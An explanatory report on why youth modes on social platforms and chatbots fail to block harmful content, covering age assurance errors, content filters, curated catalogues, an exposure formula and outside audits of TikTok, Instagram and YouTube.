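# Why youth modes let harmful content through, and how AI assistants can verify and enforce age-specific behaviour

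## What a youth mode is and the steps at which it can fail

A youth mode is a restricted version of an online service for users under a set age. Companies offer it under many names, such as kids mode, teen account and minor mode. Unlike a ban, it lets children use the service, but they see less of it, can reach fewer people through it, or get different answers from it. Governments have recently tried both approaches. Australia has barred under-16s from social media since 10 December 2025 (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, 2026). The European Union's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, instead requires "appropriate and proportionate" protection for minors and gives platforms considerable freedom in how they provide it.

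Platforms' child safety features often do not work. Priyadarshini (2026), in *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features*, reported on a test of 86 such features across those four services, which found that more than half were broken, buried or missing.

The simplest youth mode is a curated children's app, where someone approves the videos in advance and the child can watch nothing else. TikTok's mode for under-13s in the United States works this way, as does the strictest of YouTube's parental settings. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2025) describes those settings as ranging from approved content only to nearly adult access. A teen account on a social network such as Instagram keeps the ordinary app, including its endless posts from strangers, but makes the profile private, filters out sensitive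 posts and makes it harder for strangers to send messages. A teen setting in a chatbot, such as the ChatGPT for Teens that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026, has no catalogue of content to approve or remove in advance, because the model writes each reply during the conversation.

These designs differ in how much content people can check before a teenager sees it. A person could in principle watch every video in a small catalogue, but not everything uploaded to a social network. Nobody can check a chatbot's replies in advance, because it generates each one only after the teenager sends a message.

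### From an age signal to a feed

According to Lueks and colleagues, a service essentially has to classify its users, classify its content, and match the two. In a real product, the matching takes several steps, and each can fail while the others work. Suppose a fourteen-year-old opens a video app and swipes to the next video.

1. The service has already assigned her account an age category, the age group that its other systems will read. It did so from an age signal, which is any evidence it holds about her age: a typed birth date, a face scan, an identity document, a pattern of use. If she typed her older sister's birth year at sign-up, the category is wrong, and every later step will work faithfully from the wrong category.
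2. The service passes the category to its other systems, such as the recommender, search, messaging and advertising. The possible failure here is a gap in coverage. A system that never receives the category, or ignores it, treats her as an adult.
3. Each system applies a rule for that category, for example that under-18s see no gambling videos. The rule may be missing or too narrow. The EU's ban on advertising to minors based on profiling covers only advertisements that a platform takes money to promote. An influencer's paid endorsement therefore falls outside it, as Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, point out.
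4. A filter or model decides whether this particular video falls under the rule, and sometimes it decides wrongly. The share of items in a youth mode that still break the mode's own standard is its residual rate.
5. Monitoring catches some of these errors afterwards, through users' reports, moderators' spot checks or automated rescans. It fails when a harmful video stays up, and also when the company removes the video without finding out which step let it through.

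A tester who sees a gambling advertisement in a teenager's feed cannot tell from the feed alone whether the advertising system never received the user's age category, had no rule about gambling, or misclassified the advertisement. These failures need different fixes. For example, a better filter does not help if the system never received the age category.

A youth mode can also fail because its protections are too hard to find. In the test of 86 features, a feature passed only if it worked and a child could reach it easily. Fifty-one failed, according to Horváth (2026), in *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten*. The testers could not get nine of them to work at all, 34 did not protect adequately, and eight lay so deep in the settings that the testers did not count them as realistically available. Those eight may have sound rules and accurate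 filters, but only for a child who finds the setting. The platforms dispute several of the findings, and the test left out the supervision tools that parents control from their own accounts.

### Age assurance and its two errors

Age assurance is the collective name for methods of establishing a person's age. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the international standard on the subject, recognises three kinds. Age verification takes the age from an authoritative source, such as a passport or a bank that has already identified its customer. Age estimation calculates an age from the body, most often from a picture of the face. Age inference deduces an age from behaviour and circumstances, such as what someone watches or how long the account has existed. (Lueks and colleagues add parental control and consent as a fourth approach, which the ISO/IEC standard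 leaves out of its scope.)

The Age Verification Providers Association, the industry's trade body, does not count a typed birth date as age assurance in its *Definitions*, nor a ticked box confirming that a visitor is over 18, though it accepts either as supporting evidence alongside a real check. Yet social platforms rely mainly on the age that users declare when they open an account, as Eltaher and colleagues note. Many youth modes therefore start from a declared age without any age assurance.

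Any method of sorting users by age can make two kinds of error. A missed minor is a user below the age limit whom the service treats as above it, and a restricted adult is an adult whom the service wrongly places in the youth mode. If the method produces an estimated age or a score, the company can trade one error for the other by moving the cut-off. For example, if a face must look older to pass, the service will miss fewer minors but restrict more adults.

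Adults wrongly placed in a youth mode also have more reason to complain than minors whom the age estimate misses, because the adults lose features while the minors get the ordinary service. Users placed in ChatGPT for Teens by mistake can have the protections removed by verifying their age, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026), so misclassified adults must supply further proof. A company that adjusted its cut-off based on complaints alone would probably become more lenient over time.

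Sources use the phrase "false positive" in opposite senses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that estimates age from faces. On its result pages, such as *daon_001* (2026) for an algorithm by the company Daon, a false positive is a missed minor, meaning a person younger than the threshold whom the software places at or above it. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a detector that identifies minors in chat conversations. Its false positives are restricted adults, meaning adults whom it classified as minors. Both usages are correct because a "positive" is whatever a test is meant to detect, and NIST's test is meant to detect people who are old enough.

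NIST and Zhang and colleagues also use different denominators. NIST gives the share of people of a given true age whom the software gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues report precision, the share of speakers flagged as minors who are minors, which depends on the mix of users. The speaker is a minor in half of their test conversations. On a service where minors are a small fraction of users, a detector with the same error rates for each group would have lower precision, because there would be many more adults to flag by mistake.

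### How outsiders test a youth mode

Outside auditors can see only what a service shows on screen, not the age category, rules or filter behind it. They therefore open test accounts that pose as users of a chosen age, make the accounts behave in a fixed way, and record and label everything the service shows them. A minor's account alone shows what share of the items is harmful. Comparing it with an adult's account that differs only in age reveals what the service changes for the minor.

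Solarova and colleagues ran such pairs on TikTok in December 2025. Each pair had a "minor" of 16 or 17 and an "adult" of 20 or 21, of the same gender and with the same interest, both connecting through Germany. The birth date entered at registration was the only signal of age. The researchers kept the age gap small because a teenager and a forty-year-old would differ in taste as well as in legal status. Before the measurements began, each account spent a day acquiring its interest by searching for relevant videos, watching them to the end and liking them. Both members of a pair then scrolled for the same hour each day for ten days, so that whatever was popular at the time affected both.

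The three pairs in the final analysis were shown 7,095 videos. A vision-language model, which reads images and text together, examined three frames from each video and sorted the videos by type of advertising. Two of the researchers then labelled 113 videos by hand. The model was right in 90.3% of cases according to one researcher and 88.5% according to the other. The final analysis excluded a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its feeds filled up with AI-generated satire and Pakistani political disputes, which the model sometimes misread and the humans also found hard to label.

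Eltaher and colleagues used human reviewers instead. They set up test accounts with ages of 13 and 18 on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and labelled 3,000 videos using a shared list of harms. One researcher judged each video. If that researcher labelled it harmful, a second reviewed it, and disagreements went to a third and sometimes a fourth. This process is good at correcting videos wrongly labelled harmful, but worse at catching harmful videos that the first researcher passed, because those did not go through the same review.

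In their best-known comparison, 15% of the videos that YouTube served to 13-year-old accounts during passive scrolling counted as harmful, against 8.17% for 18-year-old accounts. These figures depend heavily on the study's set-up. Almost all of the harm was graded as low severity, which included jokes and satire on sensitive themes, and the researchers had chosen the least restrictive parental setting for the child accounts. They also acknowledge that adults judged what harms a 13-year-old, that they skipped every video not in English, and that new accounts that never like or follow anything are unusual. Most of these weaknesses apply to both age groups, so they don't easily explain the gap between them.

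Other audits count features rather than videos. A study cited in the California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026) found that 64% of Meta's teen safety tools were ineffective and only 17% worked as described. Such counts help identify what is broken, but they don't measure exposure to harmful content, because a failed reminder to take a break counts as much as a failed filter for self-harm posts.

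The largest platforms in the EU must also pay for yearly official audits, but these have revealed very little about how well the platforms sort users by age. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that YouTube's auditors wrote that they had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that the service tells minors from adults, but gave no method or figures. Meta's auditors accepted users' stated ages as conclusive. Test accounts don't provide the missing evidence, because a test account for a minor normally declares a minor's birth date and so skips the step at which a real child is most likely to go undetected.

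This is one reason an audit cannot show how common exposure is among real children. It measures a rate per video for a new account, often with a single interest, in one country over a few days. Real teenagers have several interests, years of viewing history and friends who send them things. Many children also use services they are too young to use. In a survey of 10,092 adolescents aged 11 to 15, 63.8% of those under 13 said they used social media, although the main platforms set a minimum age of 13.

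Surveys measure more directly how many children are affected. Eltaher and colleagues quote a finding by the Children's Commissioner for England that nearly 45% of children aged 8 to 17 had encountered harmful content on social media. But such survey answers do not show which step failed, or whether the child was in a youth mode at the time.

### A formula for exposure

Errors in sorting users and errors in sorting content combine in a simple way:

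E = m·a + (1 − m)·r

Here E is the share of harmful items among everything a service shows to minors, m is the share of minors it misses, a is the rate of harmful items in the ordinary service, and r is the residual rate of the youth mode. For a chatbot, the items are replies. Missed minors see harmful items at rate a and the rest see them at rate r, so E is the average of the two rates, weighted by the number of minors in each group. All three rates use the youth mode's standard for "harmful", so a includes items that break that standard even if they are acceptable for adults.

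The formula assumes that minors in both groups see about the same number of items, which is doubtful. In the TikTok audit, the adult accounts got through 4,700 videos and the minors' accounts 2,395 in the same hours, mainly because TikTok served the adults shorter videos. If missed minors scroll through an adult feed at that pace, their share of everything minors see is larger than m. The formula also applies the ordinary service's average rate to them, though a child's interests may well lead to a higher or lower rate.

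A minor's test account measures r and its adult twin approximates a, but neither measures m, which has to come from data on how accurate age checks are and how often children misstate their age. Better filtering inside the youth mode lowers r but does not change m·a, so even a flawless youth mode would leave the missed minors exposed. Better age checks move children from the rate a to the rate r, which helps only if r is lower than a. In most of Eltaher and colleagues' comparisons, the 13-year-old accounts encountered more harmful videos than the 18-year-old ones. Where that holds, recognising more minors would not by itself reduce the harmful content they see.

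The formula does not account for adults placed in the youth mode. A service could reduce m to zero by treating every user as a child. E would then equal r, but every adult would be in the youth mode. British data protection rules allow a version of this. Under the Age Appropriate Design Code, as Lueks and colleagues describe it, a service that children are likely to use must either treat all its users as children or find a reliable way to tell children from adults.

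## How content is chosen inside youth modes

A company building a children's version of its service can remove unsuitable material from everything people have uploaded, or it can start with an empty catalogue and add only what someone has approved. Instagram's teen accounts filter out unsuitable content, while TikTok's mode for under-13s shows only approved content. TikTok's *Protecting teens online* calls this mode "a curated viewing experience".

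A filter removes videos judged harmful but shows those that nobody has judged, so it tends to fail by letting harmful videos through. A curated catalogue includes only approved videos and tends to fail by offering too little that a child wants to watch. This can also lead to harm, because a bored child may leave for the ordinary service.

### How a filter decides

A filter is usually a trained model that scores each item for several kinds of harm. *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2025) used a typical example, OpenAI's moderation model, to check the text that accompanies TikTok videos. The model gives each text separate scores between 0 and 1 for sexual content, violence, self-harm and other harms. A higher score means higher confidence that the text contains that kind of material.

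The company picks a threshold and hides every post that scores above it. A youth mode can use the same scores as the adult service with a lower threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 for adults and 0.3 for teenagers, for example, a suggestive joke that scores 0.4 is hidden only from teenagers. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful posts, but it also hides more harmless ones. *Scary Feeds*, by the US nonprofit Accountable Tech, mentions a case in which Instagram's policy on sensitive content also limited teenagers' access to safe LGBTQ+ posts for months.

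Even an accurate filter leaves many errors in a large catalogue. Suppose that a million new videos arrive in a day and that 5% of them are unsuitable for teenagers. The filter catches 95% of the unsuitable ones and wrongly hides 2% of the rest. It then removes 47,500 unsuitable videos and 19,000 harmless ones, and 2,500 unsuitable videos remain among about 931,000 suitable ones. The residual rate is about 0.27%, which sounds low, but the next day brings another 2,500. Real volumes are of this order or larger. TikTok removed more than 153 million videos for breaking its rules between October and December 2024, according to Eltaher and colleagues, which is about 69,000 an hour. (Those removals applied to users of all ages.)

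The share of unsuitable videos in a teenager's feed can also differ from their share of the catalogue after filtering, because a recommender selects which of the remaining videos to show. If unsuitable videos hold people's attention better than average, a recommender that favours watch time will show them disproportionately often.

Approving every video in advance suits a children's app but not a social network, because of the time it takes. At 30 seconds a video, checking a catalogue of 10,000 takes about 83 hours, while checking a million uploads would take more than 8,000 hours, or a day's work for about a thousand reviewers.

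### What YouTube, Instagram and TikTok showed to 13-year-olds' accounts

The audit by Eltaher and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* in March 2026, measured how much harmful content gets past the filters on three platforms. Some accounts only scrolled, while others alternated scrolling with keyword searches, except on Instagram, where searches on the web version mostly returned user profiles. The table gives the share of videos that the researchers labelled harmful and the average time until the first harmful video, in minutes and seconds.

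| Platform and behaviour | Harmful, age 13 | Harmful, age 18 | First harmful video, age 13 | First harmful video, age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, scrolling only | 15.00% | 8.17% | 3:06 | 3:31 |
| Instagram, scrolling only | 14.17% | 8.17% | 4:02 | 4:12 |
| TikTok, scrolling only | 7.83% | 5.67% | 3:49 | 8:10 |
| TikTok, with searches | 7.83% | 4.67% | 4:43 | 4:31 |
| YouTube, with searches | 8.00% | 8.33% | 1:28 | 2:35 |

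Each percentage comes from only two accounts, which watched 300 videos each, so the 15% and 8.17% for YouTube represent 90 and 49 harmful videos. (The reported total for the whole study is 3,000 videos, although twenty accounts at 300 each would make 6,000.) If each video were an independent draw, gaps as large as those in the first two rows would rarely occur by chance. The gap for scrolling on TikTok, 47 videos against 34, could easily be due to chance.

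But one recommender picks all the videos for an account, and each choice may influence the next, so the videos are not independent. The other two 13-year-old accounts on YouTube also scrolled through 100 videos each before their first search. Only 7% of those videos were harmful, the same share as for the 18-year-old accounts at that stage. The scrolling-only accounts went on to 300 videos, so their feeds may have become worse later. Or the two pairs may have received different feeds by chance. Two accounts per condition are too few to tell.

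The data give good reason to doubt that YouTube's filter kept much harmful material from these accounts, though only at the weakest parental setting. A working youth mode should have produced a clearly lower rate of harmful material than the adult service, and no platform in the study did so. The data don't establish that YouTube shows 13-year-olds nearly twice as much harmful material as adults.

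Eltaher and colleagues suggest that recommenders may push extreme videos to young users because young users engage with them more. The test accounts never liked, commented on or followed anything, so the study cannot test that explanation.

The platforms also rank differently depending on the severity of the harm. YouTube showed no high-severity videos to the 13-year-old accounts that only scrolled. TikTok's overall rate of harmful videos was about half of YouTube's, but up to four of its 600 videos were high-severity, a category that included videos such as a drunk driver showing off. For a parent worried mainly about the worst material, YouTube does better than its overall rate of 15% suggests.

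### Two verdicts on TikTok's under-13 mode

Approving videos in advance should leave fewer errors than filtering. Figueira and colleagues tested this on TikTok's under-13 mode, which they call Kids Mode, using 19 test accounts with stated ages of 3, 7 or 11. TikTok showed these accounts 485 different videos a total of 1,471 times. Two researchers labelled every video separately, then resolved their disagreements together.

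They first asked whether each video was "child-directed", a term from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, the US law on collecting data from children under 13. A video counted as child-directed if it met any one of four criteria:

- it contained characters, celebrities or toys that appeal to children
- it contained activities that appeal to children, such as play-acting or simple songs
- it showed young children
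- it advertised something to children

Of the 485 videos, 401 (83%) met none of these criteria, which is the result the study is known for. Nature was the most common of TikTok's own content categories.

They also looked for unsuitable material and found it in nine videos. One or more showed sexually suggestive text on screen, but the usual problem was a song with sexual or profane lyrics, playing over pictures of scenery, sports or pets that were themselves harmless. OpenAI's moderation model found nothing wrong in the written descriptions. A reviewer who watched these videos without sound would probably have approved most of them, and Figueira and colleagues question whether TikTok's selection process checks sound, pictures and text thoroughly. The nine videos accounted for 15 of the 1,471 showings, or about 1%. (The researchers also found six unlabelled advertisements.)

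The catalogue seemed small. On the account tracked longest, about a quarter of the videos repeated, typically 376 videos after their first showing and never more than 384, as expected from a list of fewer than 400 videos that restarts when it ends. The stated age made no detectable difference to what an account was shown, but each comparison used only about 50 videos per account and could have missed a modest effect.

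In June 2026 the Cybersafety Research Center, a joint initiative of New York University and Northeastern University, judged the same mode one of the few successes among the 86 child safety features it tested. The mode met the two criteria given in the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, which are that a feature works as described and that a child can realistically use it. i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* reports that a child who enters a birth date showing they are under 13 goes straight into the mode, which has no open search, messaging or algorithmic feed. In Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*, Laura Edelson, who led the research, says that for the youngest users "just removing that risky service" works very well, compared with putting a guardrail around it.

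Both verdicts can be right, because the researchers tested different things. The centre tested whether TikTok had removed the features that expose young children to harm. Figueira and colleagues tested whether the remaining videos were made for children. A feed of waterfall videos would pass the first test but fail the second. The product may also have changed between the two tests, since the centre only began its work in December 2025.

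The 83% of videos that were not child-directed were not necessarily harmful. A waterfall video, for example, falls into this group but does a seven-year-old no damage. The legal definition of "child-directed" is meant to identify services that are aimed at children and so need a parent's consent before collecting their data, not to judge whether content is suitable. The nine videos are the evidence of unsuitable content, and they count against TikTok because the catalogue is small enough for people to check completely.

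Figueira and colleagues also argue that children who find nothing they like may lie about their age and move to the ordinary app, where the researchers easily found videos about all 25 popular children's shows, films and games they searched for. This is plausible, but their study involved no children, so it cannot show how many would leave. TikTok makes switching somewhat harder, because children who have entered a birth date that makes them under 13 cannot sign up again with an older one on the same device, according to Duffy, in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*. This does not stop children who enter a false date the first time.

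### Instagram's teen accounts and the 0.3% reply

In spring 2025 Accountable Tech tested Instagram's youth mode, which relies on filtering. Five volunteers aged 18 to 22, from the youth coalition Design It For Us, each created an account for a fictional teenager. They used their accounts for up to an hour a day for two weeks and took screenshots or recordings of anything they found "harmful, disturbing, or obscene". Instagram had placed all five accounts under its strictest setting for sensitive content.

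The volunteers flagged 61 items. All five test accounts received sexual content, and four received content about body image or disordered eating, such as a video that described being skinny as "a lifestyle, not a phase". All 61 were recommendations from accounts that the test accounts did not follow.

Meta, which owns Instagram, responded in The Washington Post's *Gen Z users and a dad tested Instagram Teen Accounts* (2025) that the testers were biased and that some of the items were unobjectionable or comparable to the humour in a PG-13 film, the American rating that warns parents of children under 13. It also said 61 items were less than 0.3% of what the testers had probably seen.

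Even if that number is right, it is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a teenager sees 200 items a day and each has a 0.3% chance of being one that a tester would flag. If the items are independent, the chance of seeing at least one that day is

1 − 0.997²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45, or about 45%.

Over a week of such days, it is above 98%. Even when the rate per item is small, anyone who scrolls enough is almost certain to see harmful content, and short videos make it easy to scroll through many items.

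In reality the items were not independent. Of the 35 sexual items reported, 28 came from one account, an average of two a day, while another account had only two flagged items of any kind in two weeks. The first account also received ten consecutive videos that were nearly all sexual, disturbing, shaming or about vaping. If flagged items always came in runs of ten, the same 0.3% average would give only about a 6% chance of meeting a run on a given day, but a teenager who met one would see ten flagged items in a row. The average doesn't show that some teenagers see almost no flagged content while a few have feeds full of it.

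Meta's percentage also depends on an estimate of how much the testers watched. For 61 items to be less than 0.3%, the five testers must have seen more than 20,000 items, or about 290 a day each. At an hour a day, that is about twelve seconds per item. People who swipe quickly could do this, but an hour was the maximum, not the average. If the testers had watched for a full hour every day at 20 seconds per item, the pace Eltaher and colleagues used, the rate would be nearly 0.5%.

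The numerator is just as uncertain, because Accountable Tech deliberately gave the testers no definition of harmful content, and they recorded what struck them instead of labelling everything they saw. The tester who flagged 28 sexual items estimated that by the end of one session about 80% of the feed was relationship content or crude sex jokes. If that is roughly right, the flagged items were a small selection of that content. Some flagged items might also not have met a stricter definition, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the 61 items imply.

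Meta's criticism of the sample is fair. Five new accounts over two weeks cannot show how often real teenagers see such material, and the testers acknowledged this. They came from a campaigning organisation, were looking for problems, and could like and save posts, which steers the recommender. One tester liked a few sexually suggestive videos, marked another as interesting, and saw the feed change dramatically. But real 16-year-olds do this too, and a filter that stops working once a teenager shows interest gives little protection. Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler repeated the test without liking, commenting on or saving anything. Within ten minutes, Instagram recommended a video celebrating a man who had passed out from drinking. Later, alcohol and nicotine products appeared as often as once in every five videos. This was a single account, but it suggests that the testers' likes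 were not the whole explanation.

The objection about labelling is weaker. People will disagree about some of the milder flagged memes, but Meta's own definition of sensitive content, as The Washington Post quotes it, includes anything "sexually explicit or suggestive". Meta had therefore said it would try to keep suggestive jokes out of teenagers' recommendations, even those suitable for a PG-13 film. Meta also said it was looking into why Instagram had recommended a fraction of the flagged items, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the report as "manufactured".

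Accountable Tech's test had no adult account for comparison, a gap that Meta did not mention. Without one, the test cannot check Meta's promise that teenagers would be "even less likely" to get sensitive recommendations. The "control" was another teen account, which followed celebrities instead of fitness or diet accounts. The test therefore shows that sensitive content got through the filter, but not how much the filter removed. Accountable Tech's statement that the content restrictions "failed 100% of the time" means only that every account received at least one flagged item.

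The measured share of harmful content that gets through a youth mode depends heavily on who decides what is harmful. For 13-year-old accounts on Instagram, Eltaher and colleagues found a rate of 14.17%, nearly fifty times Meta's figure. They labelled every video against a long list that included mild satire, whereas Accountable Tech counted only what its testers chose to report. The rate in TikTok's curated mode, about 1% of showings, is worse than that of Instagram's filtered mode by Meta's figure, but far better by Eltaher and colleagues' figure. A company or researcher can prove that a youth mode meets a standard only after someone has written the standard down and applied it to everything in a sample.

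### Catalogues too thin or too childish to use

Youth modes that rely on approved catalogues can end up with too little suitable content, as happened in China. The country's internet regulator introduced youth modes for short-video apps in 2019, at first mainly to limit screen time. In 2023 the Shanghai Consumer Council tested the "teenager mode" of 20 large video and livestreaming apps and found that they lacked relevant content for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *‘Teenager Mode’ in Video Apps Has Flaws, Authorities Find*. Some showed empty pages, and many offered food recommendations where the council had expected educational videos. People in the industry blamed a shortage of content made for teenagers.

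Teenagers and parents were still complaining about the modes in January 2025, when Legal Daily (法治日报) investigated them in *内容低幼,功能简配!孩子上网不爱看未成年人模式该咋办?*. A middle-school pupil in Tianjin opened a video app's minor mode for the reporter and found nursery rhymes, young children's cartoons and basic lessons in reading and counting. Other parents complained that 6-year-olds and 16-year-olds got the same version. A boy in his second year of middle school in Ningbo had switched the mode off using an adult's identity details bought online. Some parents also said that violent or sexually suggestive content still appeared in certain apps' minor modes, so an approved catalogue can bore teenagers and still contain harmful material.

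Zhu Wei, a media law scholar whom 法治日报 interviewed, attributes the shortage to commercial incentives rather than strict censorship. Few people and companies make content for minors, he argues, because platforms direct viewers towards whatever earns money. Sorting content by age is also expensive, so most platforms don't do it properly. If he is right, telling platforms to approve more videos won't help much, because there are too few good ones to approve. He proposes that platforms send more viewers to creators who make good videos for minors.

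More recent figures suggest that few minors use the modes regularly. *移动互联网未成年人模式发展定位、存在问题与创新路径* (方, 吴 and 杨, 2026), a paper from Beijing Normal University, reports a 2025 survey in which 23.9% of minors said that they always or often used a minor mode. Another 48.3% had never used one or did not know of it. The paper attributes this partly to the approved lists, which it describes as safer but poorly matched to teenagers, who want entertainment and interaction more than science lessons. The survey can't isolate that cause, because its largest group mixes children who rejected the mode with children who had never heard of it, and because the modes mostly depend on a parent or child choosing to turn them on.

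Low use matters because a child who leaves the youth mode meets harmful items at the ordinary service's rate, as does a minor whom the age check missed. In the following example, all figures except the 24% are invented. On the ordinary service, 8% of items are harmful by the youth mode's standard. A strict catalogue in which 0.1% of items are still harmful, used by only 24% of minors, would leave minors' overall exposure at about 6.1%. A looser mode in which 1% are harmful, used by 80% of minors, would reduce it to 2.4%. A weaker filter can therefore protect more children if they are willing to stay in the mode.

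China's regulator issued guidelines in November 2024 that ask app providers to build a dedicated pool of content for minors and to recommend items from it according to age. At least one video platform has gone further, according to 法治日报. If users under 14 have registered under their real names, it puts them into youth mode and doesn't let them leave on their own. It also offers different videos for different ages and lets children search within the approved material.

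方 and colleagues want to replace the fixed list with personalised recommendations, which an AI system would screen first and people would check in high-risk categories. That would probably make the modes more appealing, but it would also bring back the filter's problem, that new material arrives faster than people can watch it. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, removed 202,000 videos in under a month in December 2025 to protect minors. One of its main targets was a new kind of AI-made cartoon that looks like children's animation but has disturbing content. Under the definition Figueira and colleagues used, such a cartoon would count as child-directed because it has animated characters, while a harmless video of a waterfall would not.

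## Search, messaging and settings that the content filter does not cover

The filters described so far score posts and videos, but a teenager on a social network also types searches, taps on suggested ones, reads comments, receives messages, sees suggested contacts and can change her settings. Those filters don't cover a suggested search, which is a few words of text, or a suggested contact, which is a person. A private message may be harmlessly worded and still come from a forty-year-old stranger. The company therefore needs a separate age rule for each feature, and a rule that works in the feed may be missing from search.

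The companies' own announcements show how many parts of a platform need protection. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) examined 352 press releases and safety blog posts about YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Meta's apps, and sorted the risks they addressed into seven problem areas.

### Search suggestions on TikTok

In 2025 the British campaign group Global Witness set up seven new TikTok accounts with a stated age of 13, on factory-reset phones with no search history. Global Witness turned on restricted mode, an optional setting that TikTok says limits sexually suggestive content. Nicolaci da Costa reports in *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says* that three of the accounts got sexualised search suggestions the first time the tester tapped the search bar. The tester reached pornography within a few clicks on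 all seven accounts.

TikTok listed sexual search terms under "you may like", so the testers could run a search by tapping on one, without typing anything. According to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*, the most extreme results were films of penetrative sex, which had got past moderation because they were embedded in innocent-looking content. TikTok therefore failed to protect a 13-year-old at two points, first when it suggested a sexual search and again when its video filter missed the film.

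Global Witness first found sexual search suggestions on TikTok in April 2025, during other research, and told the company, which said it had taken immediate action. In late July and early August, the group repeated the test with four new accounts and found sexual suggestions again. TikTok then said it had removed the videos that broke its rules and improved its search suggestions. It also said it removes nine in ten violating videos before anyone views them, but that figure doesn't cover search suggestions.

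The test used seven accounts and had no adult accounts for comparison, so it can't show how common such suggestions are or what the youth mode changed. But the accounts were new and had the stricter setting on, so the testers' behaviour is unlikely to explain suggestions that appeared at the first tap. Ordinary users had also complained in comments about their search recommendations.

People vs Big Tech's *TikTok parental controls fail to protect children* (2026) later found similar problems with other topics. Testers used four accounts with a stated age of 13 and restricted mode on. They searched for hashtags about thinness or depression, then for terms linked to anorexia or self-harm, and found posts promoting eating disorders and self-harm within 10 to 30 minutes. TikTok also suggested a search for "cvts tutorial" to one account, where "cvts" is a deliberate misspelling of "cuts". The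 test was not a strict repeat of the Global Witness test, because the testers typed harmful terms themselves.

The Cybersafety Research Center's June 2026 report on 86 safety features found that TikTok suggested the search "how to pretend to eat your food" to a teen account that had searched for eating disorder content. The researchers told TikTok, and a New York Times reporter checked the feature later that month. *Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds* (The Star, 2026) reports that the harmful search suggestions were gone, but that after a few searches about dieting, the page of suggested posts filled with young women showing off their collarbones and congratulating themselves on not eating.

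Such repairs may fail to last partly because many of the features rely on lists of blocked words. On TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram, testers could get around the block by typing "eating disorser". Duffy reported that Instagram's autocomplete also suggested misspelled versions. A list has to include every spelling and every new code word, and blocking sexual terms does not block terms related to anorexia.

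### Search results for four ages in three countries

*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026), the largest of these audits, compared search with the feed. It used test accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40, three for each age in each country. The accounts collected 36,971 videos in two rounds. In the winter of 2025–26 they only scrolled. In April 2026 they scrolled, searched for 21 keywords in the local language, such as "casino", "blood" and "restrictive diets", and scrolled again. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model then labelled about one in seven of the videos, using eight frames, the caption and a transcript from each.

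The table gives the share labelled harmful in the April round for the youngest and oldest accounts.

| Country and stated age | Feed before searching | Search results |
|---|---|---|
| France, 13 | 9.5% | 41.5% |
| France, 40 | 21.8% | 55.6% |
| Italy, 13 | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Italy, 40 | 7.5% | 49.2% |
| Sweden, 13 | 12.5% | 36.7% |
| Sweden, 40 | 11.1% | 43.7% |

Across all twelve combinations of age and country, between 35% and 56% of search results were harmful. TikTok showed no visible block or warning, and a stated age of 13 made little difference. These findings matter more than the high rate itself, which is unsurprising when the account has searched for "casino". After the searches, the feeds returned to roughly their earlier rates of harmful content.

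Saffari and Pierri conclude that searching flattened the age differences seen in France and Sweden, which is true of the ratios between rates. In the French feeds, the highest rate among the four ages was about three times the lowest, while in search it was only a third higher. But the French gap barely changed in percentage points, from 15 in the feeds to 14 in search.

Content that TikTok allows for adults but restricts for minors, such as gambling and sexually suggestive videos, gives a clearer sign that search lacks an age rule. In Sweden, such content made up 8.6% of the winter feeds for 13-year-olds' accounts and 24.5% for 40-year-olds' accounts. In the April search results, the figures were 24.4% and 25.9%. TikTok therefore seems to have protected the younger Swedish accounts in the feed but hardly at all in search, although the two rounds were months apart. In France, a gap of about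 ten points between the age groups remained in search.

All accounts used the same keywords, so the results don't show whether TikTok's search ignores age or whether the keywords lead to the same pool of videos. Either way, a 13-year-old can find restricted videos that an effective age rule would have removed from that pool.

The weakest part of the study is the labelling. On a reference set of 290 videos, the model agreed with human annotators 75% of the time. But the humans labelled about a third of these videos harmful and the model about a quarter, and two judges who did so at random would already agree on 57%. Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

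κ = (0.75 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.42

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The human annotators reached a κ of only 0.54 with each other before discussing their differences, so the task is hard for people too.

The model missed 48 of the 100 videos that the humans had labelled harmful and wrongly flagged 24 of the other 190. It therefore undercounted harmful videos overall, and the published rates are more likely to be too low than too high. The size of the undercount is hard to estimate because the model's error rate probably varies between sets of videos. If it wrongly flagged 13% of harmless videos everywhere, as it did in the reference set, almost every feed should score at least 13%, but three of the twelve scored around 7%.

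These errors cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the finding that search shows a higher share of harmful content than the feed. Random mistakes tend to shrink the difference between two groups, so they would be more likely to hide a jump from 9.5% to 41.5% than to create one. The jump could be false if the model over-flagged search results specifically, for instance because a caption contained the word "casino". Nobody separately checked the model's accuracy on search results. Between 20% and 25% of the search results contained one of the keywords in the caption or transcript. If the model had wrongly flagged all of these, about 20% of the French 13-year-olds' search results would still be harmful, twice the rate in their feed, but the increase for the Swedish 13-year-olds would disappear.

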